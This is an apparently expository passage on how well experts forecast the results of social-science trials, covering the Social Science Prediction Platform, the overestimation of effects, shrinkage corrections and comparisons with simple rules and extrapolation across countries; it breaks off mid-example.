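In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 of their own advertisements. The advertisements differed only slightly in how well they persuaded people, and common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited help in predicting which ones would do better.

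The economist Nicholas Otis collected forecasts from academics for seven large trials in Kenya and three other countries, and found evidence that forecasters improve as the differences grow. Individual academics picked the better of two programmes only about 65% of the time. The average forecast of 30 academics picked it about 86% of the time, and more often when Otis counted only pairs of programmes whose measured effects clearly differed. Near-equal pairs had lowered the score, as the formula implies. But the large gain from averaging shows that much of the individuals' error was noise in their judgment, unrelated to how similar the programmes were.

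The reply doesn't account for every mistake. The gym forecasters gave a figure for each programme, so any who suspected that the programmes hardly differed could have given them nearly the same figure. The experts at the conferences had to name one message as the best, so it is unclear from their answers whether they expected a large difference or a trivial one. The reply also doesn't account for errors of size. Researchers who expected a nudge to add 4 points in government were wrong about an average over 243 nudges, which sampling error hardly affects.

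In the three countries where the wallet experiment used every amount, wallets with $94.15 came back 26 percentage points more often than wallets without money. A gap that large should have made the order of the return rates easy to forecast, but nearly half of the economists predicted the reverse.

When trial arms have similar effects, choosing the wrong one makes little difference. A health system that had sent 100,000 patients the flu-jab messages instead of the simple reminder would, on the best estimate, have lost about 250 boosters, though it might have gained some. Sending no message would have lost it more than 1,000. A planner could reasonably leave the choice between similar messages to whoever writes the texts and consult experts on decisions where the options differ more.

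### Where forecasters did better

The cases separate by how far apart the treatments were and by which measure the forecasters got wrong.

| Trial | Difference between treatments | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lost wallets | 26 points between the extremes | Sign |
| Nudge units | None to judge, since people forecast one average | Size, much less so among nudge practitioners |
| Gym programmes | From little or no effect to 27% more visits | Order |
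| Political messages | Small | Order |
| Flu-jab messages | Less than the trial could resolve | Order |
| Aid in Sierra Leone | None to judge, since there was one programme | Size, in opposite directions for two groups |

Forecasting was easiest when the treatment was familiar and the question was whether it would help. Duckworth and Milkman report that all 22 text messages in a flu-vaccination trial at Walmart pharmacies did better than no message, and 13 of the 14 booster messages clearly did. A forecast that a reminder will raise vaccinations a little will nearly always be right. It is much harder to forecast the effect of adding something to the reminder. The video, the praise, the corrections of misconceptions and the flu-jab offer all had a sensible rationale, but none improved on a plain reminder. Neither did free rides to the pharmacy in a later trial, *Megastudy shows that reminders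 boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*. A forecaster who assumed that no addition would help would have been wrong only about the ownership wording.

Wide differences between arms help forecasters only if they understand why people respond. As a group, the academics in the 2015 button-pressing study ranked widely spaced treatments well, but they had seen three of the results, which gave them a sense of scale. The economists in the wallet study had no such reference point, and the wide differences ran in a direction that their usual models rule out.

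Experts also forecast effects on people's stated views better than effects on their behaviour. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested climate messages in 63 countries. Academics predicted the effects on Americans' beliefs and support for policies better than the public did, but no group could accurately predict the effects on behaviour, measured with a tree-planting task. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, which tested messages encouraging Americans to wear masks, academics and practitioners were also more accurate than laypeople. The forecasts were correlated with the results, but all the groups overestimated the effects. The forecasters made larger errors for Democrats than for Republicans, partly because the messages had no effect on Democrats. They misjudged how the effects would differ by political party, although they surely knew that party was relevant.

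Professional experience helped the nudge practitioners but not the political ones. One plausible reason is that the nudge practitioners got better feedback. The two nudge units recorded the result of every trial, including those that found nothing, so their staff could learn how large a typical effect is. A campaign consultant sees who won the election, which is almost no evidence of whether a particular message worked. Campaigns that run their own experiments do get such feedback, but the differences between messages are small and do not follow simple rules, so consultants may learn little that they can apply to the next message. No study of these trials compared practitioners who had received feedback with others who had not. Both groups would need to make the same forecasts to separate the effect of feedback from the difficulty of the task.

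## The pooled record of forecast surveys

In most of the field trials above, each research team recruited its own forecasters, wrote its own questions and chose its own scoring method. This makes the forecasts hard to compare, and researchers cannot tell from them whether the people who overestimated the effects of nudges would also overestimate those of cash transfers. The Social Science Prediction Platform (SSPP), a free website led by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt, opened in 2020 to collect forecasts of many studies in one place and follow the same forecasters across studies. By mid-2026 it held 76,313 predictions about 150 studies.

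### From a posted study to a score

A research team that wants forecasts builds a survey from the platform's templates, then sends the link to people it has chosen, opens the survey to the public, or does both. The economists David McKenzie and Edward Miguel, who both sit on the platform's advisory board, explain this process in the World Bank's *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?* (2025).

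The site lists open studies for forecasters, giving each one's authors, country, closing date, a short abstract and the expected survey time, usually five to twenty minutes. The 2025 listings included studies of cash grants for small entrepreneurs in Iraq and of a food tax exemption in Papua New Guinea, where the question was how much of the saving would reach shoppers. In most surveys forecasters predict treatment effects, but in some they predict other quantities, such as how output per worker in Indian factories compares with that in American ones.

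Authors choose several of their questions as "key questions", usually the ones they consider most important. According to Vivalt (2025), the first 100 projects had 1,482 key questions, about 15 per project. Each key question received 36 forecasts on average.

The Social Science Prediction Platform (2025) ranks forecasters by their mean absolute error, measured in standard deviations. It ranks only people who have made at least ten numerical forecasts with known results across at least five studies. The platform also compares each person's forecasts with the average forecast for the same questions, because otherwise people could rank higher by choosing easy studies.

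Early on, researchers had to find most of the forecasters for their own studies. By early 2024, the Social Science Prediction Platform had a paid panel of more than 90 academic researchers who had agreed to take surveys regularly, and each new survey was receiving more than 60 predictions. About a year later, McKenzie and Miguel put the panel at just over 60 people, a mix of graduate students, researchers and faculty. In 2025 the platform invited applications for a second panel. It called the original one the "Superforecaster Panel", although agreeing to forecast regularly does not show that someone forecasts accurately.

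### How the form affects the forecast

Before the platform opened, DellaVigna and colleagues ran the pilot described earlier, in which 106 people forecast the results of three development trials. They randomly varied four features of the survey form.

| Feature of the form | One version | Average forecast | Other version | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect in the example shown beforehand | 0.1 SD | 0.16 SD | 0.3 SD | 0.17 SD |
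| Unit of the answer | Raw units | 0.16 SD | SD | 0.17 SD |
| Way of answering | Typing a number | 0.16 SD | Moving a slider | 0.17 SD |
| Range of the slider | −0.5 to +0.5 SD | 0.12 SD | −1 to +1 SD | 0.21 SD |

Only the slider's range made a difference. Typed answers need no preset range, but they were more scattered, with a standard deviation of 0.25 SD compared with 0.16 SD for sliders. Faculty, PhD students, other researchers and practitioners all gave similar forecasts.

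DellaVigna and colleagues concluded that 15 to 30 forecasters are enough for a study of this kind. Individual forecasts of the effect of home visits on HIV testing had a standard deviation of 0.18 SD, so the standard error of the average is about 0.05 SD with 15 forecasters (0.18/√15) and about 0.03 SD with 30. Widening the slider moved the average by 0.09 SD, two to three times these standard errors. Recruiting more people would not remove a shift that affects all of them, so the team advised using the same slider range in every study. If two platforms had equally good forecasters but different sliders, they would report different amounts of overestimation.

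### A hundred projects

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025, revised April 2026) analyses all 100 projects that researchers posted between 2020 and 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 projects, so the paper scores about 34,000 of the forecasts.

Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecasts were still a good guide to which studies had larger effects.

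The individual studies that McKenzie and Miguel describe fit this pattern. Three interventions to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia had smaller effects than experts had predicted. Housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan had no effect on some main outcomes and a negative effect on others. The estimates were typically below the forecasts, although the two overlapped. In Sierra Leone, researchers compared three ways of dividing incentive payments between community health workers and their supervisors, and the one most forecasters picked was not the most successful.

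Results were missing for 34 of the 100 projects, which may make the overestimate look smaller than it was. Researchers may take longer to finish and release studies that found no effect. If so, the 66 projects with results would have larger effects on average than all 100.

#### Who forecast better

Academics were more accurate than non-academics, but DellaVigna and Vivalt describe the advantage as slight. Expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy. In the button-pressing experiment, academics also forecast no better for treatments they had published on.

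The paid panel was more accurate than other users, but repeat forecasters in general were not, so practice alone does not seem to explain the panel's accuracy. Practice may teach forecasters little because trial results often appear years after the survey closes. The panel's members may have been better forecasters when they joined, or the payments may have led them to take more care. Telling these two explanations apart would require paying a random half of a group of volunteers.

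People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Vivalt notes that this differs from most earlier research and attributes it to overconfident forecasters, which the team could check because it followed the same people across studies. For example, Ana might rate her confidence at 8 out of 10 for one study and 6 for another, with errors of 0.20 and 0.30 SD, while Ben rates his at 5 and 3, with errors of 0.10 and 0.20 SD. Each is more accurate when more confident, but a planner who relies on the most confident person will choose Ana, whose errors are larger. Ana resembles the self-described experts in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, who were the least willing to learn from a failed pilot.

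DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well, and they identified a group of "superforecasters". DellaVigna and Pope had found no such link between their two button-pressing surveys, but only 35 people took part in both. The link matters because any ranking of thousands of people by past error will put some lucky ones at the top, and if accuracy did not carry over, the people at the top would be no better than average on the next study.

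### A wider collection of forecasting papers

*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) collects 104 social science papers, published or shared since 2015, in which people forecast the results of a study. It includes a paper only if the researchers who ran the study collected the forecasts or cooperated in collecting them, and if collecting them could not affect the outcome. The papers cover more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters. Collecting forecasts is most common among economists and in field experiments, and 70 of the papers sought forecasts from academics. Twenty-four of the papers recruited forecasters through the SSPP, so the collection partly overlaps with DellaVigna and Vivalt's data.

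#### Choosing the better of two policies

A government often has to choose between two policies without testing both. Evans and colleagues checked how often forecasts could be used to identify the policy with the larger effect, using pairs of policies that a study had measured on the same outcome. They tried six ways of combining the forecasts: the mean, the median, the highest forecast, the lowest, the share of forecasters who preferred each policy, and the mean divided by the standard deviation, which favours policies that forecasters agree on.

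Different ways of pooling forecasts can rank policies differently. Suppose that three forecasters expect policy J to raise enrolment by 2, 2 and 11 points, and policy K by 3, 4 and 5 points. J has the higher mean (5 against 4) and the higher maximum (11 against 5). K has the higher median (4 against 2) and the higher minimum (3 against 2), two of the three forecasters rank it higher, and its forecasts agree more closely. The forecaster who expected 11 points may be the only one who understood policy J, or may have made a typing error.

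Evans and colleagues found that some of the methods did better than random guessing, but they list weak to moderate accuracy in certain tasks as one caveat to using forecasts. As with the booster messages, part of the weakness could come from pairs of policies that hardly differ, which nobody can rank reliably.

#### Predicting replications

For replications, Evans and colleagues report a correlation with outcomes of 0.54 for market prices and 0.47 for average survey forecasts. The market figure is close to the 0.58 that Gordon and colleagues found in their four projects. When half of the studies replicate, a correlation of 0.54 means that the average price is about one standard deviation of prices higher for studies that replicate than for those that don't. Prices in the two groups still overlap a good deal, so forecasts are more useful for deciding which findings to retest first than for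 deciding which to believe.

#### Forecasts as the null hypothesis

Researchers normally test whether an effect differs from zero. Evans and colleagues propose testing whether it differs from the average forecast, which would show how much a result adds to what people already believed. They illustrate this with the United States results of the lost-wallet experiment, where employees reported 39% of wallets without money, 57% of those with $13 and 66% of those with $94. The economists had forecast 69%, 69% and 66%. Their forecast for the $94 wallets was exactly right, but they expected the $94 to lower reporting by 3 points compared with no money, and it raised reporting by 27. The effect was therefore 30 points from the forecast, slightly further than it was from zero.

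Testing a trial's estimate against the average forecast can make a finding of no effect informative. Suppose that a trial estimates an effect of 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.04, and that the average forecast was 0.16 SD. The estimate is only 1.25 standard errors from zero, so it is not statistically significant. But it is 2.75 standard errors below the forecast, so the trial shows that the programme does less than people expected. If the average forecast itself has a standard error of 0.02, the difference is still significant, at about 2.5 standard errors.

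Across the papers, Evans and colleagues found that studies rejected the average forecast more often than they rejected zero. Many results therefore look more informative than an ordinary test against zero suggests. But forecasters usually predict effects that are too large, so an informed reader should already expect a result below the forecast. If the forecasters in the example usually predict twice the actual effect, the corrected forecast is 0.08 SD, and the estimate of 0.05 SD is less than one standard error below it. Researchers who claim a result is surprising should therefore compare it with a corrected forecast.

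### Why forecasts run high

One cause of overestimation is publication bias, which DellaVigna and Linos blamed for most of the gap between the effects reported in journals and those found by nudge units. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists overestimated the effectiveness of interventions, the influence of psychological phenomena such as time discounting (valuing a reward less the later it comes), and the share of published findings that replicate. Unlike enthusiasm for helping people, reliance on exaggerated published findings can explain all three errors. Hope for one's own project is also an incomplete explanation, because most SSPP forecasters judge other people's studies.

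A forecaster may also think mainly of the people who respond to a treatment. Someone imagining a reading programme pictures a child who attends the lessons and improves, but the average effect also includes children who stayed at home. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, propose a way to correct for this. They argue that experts asked directly for an average will draw on the biased literature and their own hopes, and that a distribution of individual effects is easier to think about.

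The researcher begins with X, the effect when the treatment works as intended. In real conditions individual effects will range from about 0 to X, which Gelman and colleagues approximate with a normal distribution centred on X/2 with a standard deviation of X/2. Under this distribution about one person in six is harmed and one in six gains more than X. The researcher then estimates p, the proportion of people whom the treatment does not affect at all, such as patients who never take the pill. The average effect is

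$$\text{average effect} \approx (1 - p) \times \frac{X}{2}$$

Gelman and colleagues suggest a default p of 50% for direct interventions in medicine and social science, and 90% for marketing, because most people ignore it. The average effect is then X/4 or X/20, respectively. If a tutoring course raises the score of a pupil who attends and pays attention by 0.60 SD, the researcher should plan for an average effect of 0.15 SD. For an advertisement that would move an attentive reader by the same amount, the average effect should be 0.03 SD.

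These divisors are rules of thumb that the team has not tested against known results. The team tried versions of the interview with three researchers, who could easily describe the people with the largest and smallest effects but struggled with those in the middle. One researcher's estimate did not change. Another found his resulting average implausible and decided that he had probably put too many people in the group with the largest effect.

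The nudge trials give a rough check of the rule. The average effect in academic journals was 8.7 percentage points. Dividing it by 4 gives 2.2 points, and dividing it by 20 gives 0.4. The average effect in the nudge units' trials was 1.4 points, between the two, and letters and emails from a government agency plausibly fall between tutoring and marketing. The rule would give too low an estimate for a forecast that already allows for non-responders. The pilot's forecasts averaged 0.16 SD, not far above the 0.12 SD typical of development programmes, and dividing them by 4 would have given 0.04 SD.

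### Shrinking a forecast before using it

Overestimation matters most when researchers use forecasts to decide how many people a trial needs. For two groups of equal size, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{d^2}$$

where d is the expected effect in SD. The number 1.96 is the threshold for significance in standard errors, and 0.84 is the extra distance that gives an 80% chance of passing it.

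Suppose experts forecast an effect of 0.30 SD, but results in their field average half of what experts forecast. The corrected forecast is 0.15 SD. A team would recruit about 174 people per group without the correction and about 697 with it. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample because sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

If the team recruits 174 participants per group and the true effect is 0.15 SD, the trial has only about a 29% chance of detecting it. An estimate must exceed 0.21 SD to be significant, so a significant estimate would overstate the true effect by at least 40%. If a journal publishes that estimate, it becomes part of the evidence that later forecasters rely on.

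A small pilot trial is a poor substitute for the correction. Gelman and colleagues describe a pilot in which 94 of 100 treated patients and 90 of 100 untreated patients survive. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 4 points, so the data are consistent with effects from −4 to 12 points. If the true effect is 1 point, a trial planned around 4 points would need 16 times as many patients to detect it.

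#### Towards what, and by how much

Multiplying every forecast by one half pulls it towards zero. The Social Science Prediction Platform instead advises pulling forecasts towards a realistic benchmark, such as the average effect of similar programmes. Past forecasts can supply the amount:

$$\text{corrected forecast} = m + b\,(f - m_f)$$

Here f is the new forecast, m_f is the average of past forecasts, and m is the average of the results they predicted. The slope b is the average rise in the result for each one-unit rise in the forecast. Suppose past forecasts averaged 0.20 SD, the results averaged 0.10 SD and the slope was 0.3. A forecast of 0.30 SD then becomes 0.10 + 0.3 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.13 SD, and the trial needs about 930 people per group, compared with 697 if the forecast were halved. A forecast of 0.05 SD rises to 0.055 SD, because a pessimistic forecast can also be too extreme.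 Halving that forecast would give 0.025 SD and a trial of about 25,000 people per group instead of about 5,200.

One person's forecast needs much more shrinkage than a group's average, because it contains personal noise that averaging removes. Let S be the standard deviation of the group's average forecasts across studies, and V the variance of individual forecasts for the same study. When N people's forecasts are averaged, the share of their deviation from the typical forecast that is worth keeping is

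$$\frac{S^2}{S^2 + V/N}$$

In the pilot, individual forecasts for HIV testing had a standard deviation of 0.18 SD, so their variance V is about 0.032. If S is 0.10, one person's forecast keeps 24% of its deviation and the average of 20 people's forecasts keeps 86%. The slope b then corrects for any exaggeration the whole group shares.

DellaVigna and Vivalt combine shrinkage with giving more weight to accurate forecasters, and show how the resulting "optimal forecasts" can increase a trial's statistical power. The standard way to weight independent forecasts is in inverse proportion to their squared errors. If one person typically misses by 0.10 SD and another by 0.20 SD, their forecasts get weights of 80% and 20%, and the combined forecast typically misses by 0.09 SD. A simple average would typically miss by 0.11 SD, more than the better forecaster alone. Weighting does not remove errors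 that both forecasters share.

Shrinkage also cannot correct a forecast with the wrong sign. If the economists in the wallet study had halved the 3-point fall they expected, they would have predicted a fall of 1.5 points and still been wrong about the direction of the money's effect.

### What the pool can say about new settings

Forecasts that correlate well with results across many studies could reflect good judgment about places or knowledge about kinds of programmes and outcomes. In the pilot, people expected teacher training in Rwanda to raise entrepreneurship test scores by 0.29 SD and to reduce dropout by 0.02 SD. Someone who knows that programmes usually affect test scores on the material taught more than they affect dropout could forecast a larger effect on test scores without knowing anything about Rwanda.

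Separating the two kinds of knowledge requires forecasts of the same programme in several places. Suppose that a programme runs in three countries.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.30 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Forecast after halving | 0.15 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.05 SD |
| Result | 0.05 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.15 SD |

After halving, the forecasts have the right average, 0.10 SD, but they rank the countries in reverse. Their mean absolute error is 0.07 SD, compared with 0.03 SD for a forecast of 0.10 SD in every country. If each survey had covered a different programme in a single country, the forecaster would have looked well calibrated after the correction, and nobody would have noticed that her beliefs about the countries were backwards.

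Most SSPP surveys cover one study in one place, so the 66 projects with results mainly test the ability to tell strong programmes from weak ones. The hundreds of questions within those projects add little, because questions from the same project share a setting. Effects can differ a lot between settings. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* uses Vivalt's older collection of development trials to predict each study's result from other studies of the same programme and outcome. The average error was 0.17 SD, larger than the typical effect of 0.12 SD, although some of that error is sampling noise.

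Some surveys cover several places. One asked forecasters how customers' choice of words would affect the price of a laptop repair in four cities. *Fighting Poverty*, open on the Social Science Prediction Platform until November 2026, concerns attitudes to anti-poverty programmes in eight countries, including Brazil and South Africa, and whether two pieces of information change those attitudes. Surveys like these can test judgment about settings if forecasters give a separate answer for each place.

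Authors also decide which studies enter the pool. Because they post studies before the results are known, they can select on what they expect to find but not on the outcome. A finding of no effect is easier to publish if experts had predicted success, which gives authors a reason to post a study when they suspect that others are too hopeful. A pool of such studies would exaggerate how much experts overestimate effects. Other routes into the pool depend less on the authors' suspicions. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to post studies that it has accepted before seeing any results, and two foundations, Russell Sage and Alfred P. Sloan, invite researchers with new grants to post their studies. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which the SSPP is helping to organise and which should open in December 2026, will ask for forecasts of unfinished trials chosen by the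 organisers.

Experts can also misjudge the setting in which a treatment is tested. When McKenzie and his coauthors designed their Gambian study, the country had the highest rate of irregular migration per head in Africa. A new government, changes in European asylum law and the pandemic then reduced migration, but local experts still believed it was much higher. If a programme stops one in three departures, it prevents 6 per 100 people where 18 would have left, but only 1 where 3 would have left. A forecaster who correctly predicted the one-in-three reduction but assumed the higher migration rate would overestimate the number of departures prevented by a factor of six. McKenzie and Miguel suggest asking experts to forecast what will happen without the programme, and to give separate forecasts of its effect for different economic conditions. A researcher could then see whether an expert had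 misjudged the programme or the setting.

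## Expert forecasts compared with simple rules, statistical extrapolation and language models

Collecting forecasts takes experts' time, so a planner should know what predictions she could get without them. She could assume that a programme will have no effect, use a statistical model to extrapolate from earlier trials, or ask a language model. She can score each of these predictions against the result, as she would an expert's forecast.

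### Forecasting no effect

Dillon Bowen's *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* takes five existing datasets in which 640 behavioural scientists had forecast the results of experiments, and scores a simple rule on the same questions. For the gym programmes, the flu-vaccination texts and the nudge units' trials, the rule was that no treatment has any effect. For the button-pressing experiment, the rule was to interpolate linearly between results that the forecasters had seen. For a set of psychology replications, the rule was that none of the original findings was real, so only 2.5% would replicate, by chance.

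The first four rows of the table give average squared errors and the last row gives Brier scores, so lower is better in every row. The final column gives the estimated error of the best possible forecast from the experiment's own data.

| Task | Forecasters | Scientists | Simple rule | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 gym programmes (visits per week) | 90 | 6.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 22 flu-vaccination texts (people per 100) | 24 | 64.24 | 4.80 | 0.11 |
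| 126 nudge-unit trials (percentage points) | 237 | 54.59 | 7.48 | 1.13 |
| Button pressing (points) | 213 | 49,884 | 49,865 or 34,639 | 727 |
| 44 psychology replications | 76 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The scientists expected the average gym programme to add 2.5 visits a week, but it added about one visit every six weeks. They expected the average text message to raise vaccinations by 4.5 people per 100, and it raised them by 2.1. In both cases, and for the nudge units, a forecast of no effect was significantly more accurate than the scientists' forecasts.

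These errors are for individual forecasters, so they include differences between forecasters that averaging would remove. For the flu texts, the scientists overestimated the effect by 2.4 people per 100 on average. The square of that is about 5.8, so most of their squared error of 64 may have come from disagreement between forecasters. The average forecast of a large group could have come close to the zero rule's squared error of 4.8 but would not have beaten it. For the gym programmes, the same calculation gives 5.4 out of 6.0, so the forecasters shared almost all of the error, and averaging would have helped little.

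Forecasting zero also has limits that squared error does not show. It cannot rank treatments, because it gives them all the same number, and it can lead to a worse decision than an exaggerated forecast does. A health system that believed the scientists' forecast of 4.5 percentage points would have sent the texts. One that believed the forecast of zero would not have sent them, and would have missed about 2,100 vaccinations for every 100,000 patients. The zero forecast would have led to the better decision if the texts had been so expensive that they were worth sending only for a gain of 3 points or more.

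Shrinking all the scientists' forecasts by the same factor would keep their ranking but would not correct their exaggeration consistently. The measured effects were 47% of the forecasts for the flu texts, 32% for the nudge units and 7% for the gym programmes. Halving every forecast would have made the flu text forecasts almost exactly right but left the gym forecasts at about seven times the measured effect.

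### A line through three results

The rule for the button-pressing experiment uses more information. It joins the three results that the economists had seen (1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with 1 cent and 2,175 with 10 cents) with straight lines, and assumes that workers care only about their expected pay. A bonus of 4 cents is a third of the way from 1 cent to 10, so the rule predicts 2,029 + 146/3 = 2,078 points. The rule treats a cent paid two weeks later the same as a cent paid today, so it predicts 2,029 points for the delayed bonus. Workers with the two-week delay scored 2,004. The economists had expected the delay to lower the score by 71 points, but the drop was 25.

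The rule has two versions because some workers earned money for the Red Cross. The "selfish" version assumes that this does not motivate them, and the "altruistic" version assumes that it motivates them as much as earning money for themselves. The economists tied with the selfish version and did worse than the altruistic one, though the latter difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

The economists' average forecast was more accurate than the line on some treatments that involve more than the amount of pay. Two examples are the token bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points, for which the line predicts 1,572 points, and the 1% chance of $1, for which it predicts 2,029. The economists seem to have known something about how people respond to tiny payments and to lotteries, but noise in individual forecasts hid it. The average forecast of all the academics had a squared error of 12,606, about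 a third of the altruistic rule's 34,639. By the averaging formula given earlier, the average forecast of just two randomly chosen academics would have had an expected squared error of about 31,200, still slightly less than the rule's. So the title of Bowen's paper holds for individual scientists but, in this experiment, not for small groups.

In the replication data, the psychologists gave the average finding a 54% chance of replicating, but only about 32% of findings did. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the psychologists' 0.31. A regression on the original effect sizes scored 0.23, but Bowen fitted it to the replication results, which no forecaster could have seen. Answering 32% every time would have scored 0.22, but forecasters couldn't have known that rate in advance either.

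Bowen also points out that researchers tend to run experiments whose answers are not obvious, so these tasks were probably harder than the ordinary questions a planner might ask a behavioural scientist.

### Extending a trend

Simple rules also did well against experts at forecasting social trends rather than treatment effects. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), teams of social scientists received about three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and forecast the next 12 months, starting in May 2020. The benchmarks were the historical average, a random walk (in which each month equals the last one plus a random change) and a straight line through past data. The 86 teams beat all three on only one of the 12 measures. Six months later,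 with newer data, 120 teams beat all three on five measures. Their polarisation forecasts in that round had about twice the error of the straight line.

A sample of 802 members of the public did about as well as the scientists overall, though the scientists were better on four measures, including life satisfaction and polarisation. Among the scientists, those with expertise in the subject were more accurate, and so were those who used simple models and based their forecasts on past data. The first year of the pandemic was an unusual test, and predicting a trend differs from predicting what an intervention will change. For example, someone might correctly predict that a cash grant will raise life satisfaction without being able to predict next year's level.

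### Extrapolating from other countries

When researchers have already tested a treatment elsewhere, a planner has a better alternative to an expert forecast than assuming the treatment has no effect. She can take the effect measured in one country and adjust it for differences between that country and her own. Dehejia and colleagues tested how well this predicts whether parents are more likely to have a third child when their first two are of the same sex. They used 142 census samples from 61 countries, each from a particular year. On average, parents whose first two children were of the same sex were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a third.

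They paired each sample with every other one, treating one as the source of evidence and the other as the target. For each pair, they adjusted the effect in the source for the age and education of individual women in the target, then compared this prediction with the effect in the target's own data. With more than 14,000 pairs, they could plot the error against any difference between the two countries.

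When the two countries had the same level of education, the error was about zero on average. When they differed by about one point on a four-point scale of education, the error was about 10 percentage points, two and a half times the effect itself. The error was about as large when income per head differed by about $10,000. Physical distance mattered much less. For the chance of a third child, the error did not clearly rise until the countries were about 10,000 kilometres apart, and across the whole sample there was no significant link between distance and error. For this question, a neighbouring country is therefore a weak guide for an official. A distant country with a similar birth rate and mothers of a similar age would be a better one, because differences in birth rate and mothers' age predicted the error best.

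All the recorded differences together explained 72% of the variation in the errors for a third child, and 83% for the effect on whether the mother worked. A model can correct errors that are predictable from recorded differences. Dehejia and colleagues tested this by going through the samples chronologically and predicting each new country only from earlier data, with their model choosing the most comparable earlier sample. The average error in a given year ranged from 8 points too high to 5 points too low in the early years, and from 2 points too high to 3 points too low after 1985, by which time they had 54 samples. Choosing the nearest country instead was usually less accurate, especially when there were few samples, but it improved as data accumulated.

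#### When to stop extrapolating

A planner also needs to know when a prediction is too uncertain to act on. Dehejia and colleagues suggest a test based on a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the target's true effect 95% of the time. In simplified form it is

$$\hat\tau \pm 1.96\sqrt{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\hat\tau$ is the predicted effect, $\sigma_e$ is the uncertainty of the estimate, and $\sigma_p$ is how much effects differ between places for reasons that the recorded features do not explain. If the whole interval lies above the smallest effect worth having, or the whole of it below, the planner can decide without a trial. If the interval includes that effect, she should run one.

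Suppose the predicted effect is 4 points, $\sigma_e$ is 1 and $\sigma_p$ is 3. The interval runs from about −2 to 10, so it includes zero. More earlier trials would reduce $\sigma_e$ but not $\sigma_p$, so the interval would hardly narrow. The same thing happened with the census data. Even with more than 100 samples and about 10 million women, the intervals were too wide to rule out zero, and a new trial was still recommended under the test. Nearly all of the intervals did contain the effect later found in the target's data. Narrowing them would take more background data about each place, or someone who knows something about the target that the census does not record.

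### How far the next trial lands from the last

Few interventions have anything like 54 earlier trials. In the talk *Forecasting Research Results*, Vivalt reported that someone who uses a database of past impact evaluations to predict the effect in a particular study should expect to be off by more than 100%, so a prediction of 6 points would typically be wrong by more than 6 points. She said a researcher would be lucky to have five studies of the same intervention, while hundreds of features of the places and programmes could explain why the results differ. With five studies, a regression on any five features can usually fit all the results perfectly, so the fit doesn't help predict a sixth.

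Readers who rely on published standard errors get too narrow a range for the next trial's result, even when they have many earlier trials to draw on. Schorfheide and You (2025), in *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, grouped related studies, set one study in each group aside, and used the others to build an 80% interval for its estimate. If the standard errors reflected all the uncertainty, about 80% of the estimates set aside would fall inside their intervals.

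Suppose that one trial of a letter found an effect of 3 points with a standard error of 0.5, and that a second trial of the same size is under way elsewhere. If both trials measure the same true effect, the difference between their estimates has a variance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the 80% interval for the second estimate runs from 2.1 to 3.9. If the true effect varies from place to place with variance ν, the difference has the variance

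$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\nu$$

because each of the two places departs from the common average by its own amount. With ν = 2, which means that true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, the interval runs from 0.3 to 5.7.

| Groups of studies | Number of groups | Inside the interval if effects are the same everywhere | Inside after allowing for differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology experiments at 36 sites, two earlier estimates | 132 | 64% | 80% |
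| The same, five earlier estimates | 66 | 71% | 88% |
| Microcredit trials | 15 | 73% | 87% |
| Nudges of a similar kind | 66 | 38% | 95% |
| Nudges with similar outcomes | 69 | 42% | 91% |

For the nudges, fewer than half of the new estimates fell inside intervals that should have held 80% of them. The variation between true effects was typically about 15 times as large as the standard errors. The microcredit figures are much less certain. With 15 groups, coverage of 73% is statistically indistinguishable from 80%, and coverage fell as low as 53% when Schorfheide and You reshuffled the studies into other groups.

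The nudge trials had large samples and small standard errors, but their estimates may not be precise guides to the next trial. The statistical model might group a letter about one benefit with an email about another and treat the difference between them as unexplained variation. A forecaster who knows what the two messages asked people to do might expect one of them to work better. The width of the model's intervals therefore indicates how much an expert could contribute by knowing details the model leaves out, though it does not show that experts know them. In the nudge units' trials, forecasters with experience of running more than five trials overestimated the effect by 2.2 points on average. Their overestimate was 1.4 points smaller than that of forecasters with no experience, a difference that could be due to chance.

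### Choosing where to run the next trial

Extrapolation can also help planners choose where to experiment. Gechter and colleagues developed a method for the mobile-banking programme in South Asia, which had 41 possible migration corridors in Bangladesh, 60 in Pakistan and 740 in India. The planner can run trials in only a few corridors and must then decide whether to offer the programme in each of the others. A trial is useful to the extent that its result would improve those decisions.

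The method starts from a prior, a statement of what the planner believes about the effects before the new trial. It has an expected effect for every corridor, and a figure for how closely the effects in each pair of corridors go together. Suppose that the planner expects an effect of 5 in both corridor A and corridor B, with a variance of 4 in each, and that the programme costs 6 wherever it runs. On these beliefs she would offer it in neither. A trial in A, with a variance of 1 from sampling error, then finds an effect of 9. If she believes that the two effects have a correlation of 0.8, her new estimate for B is

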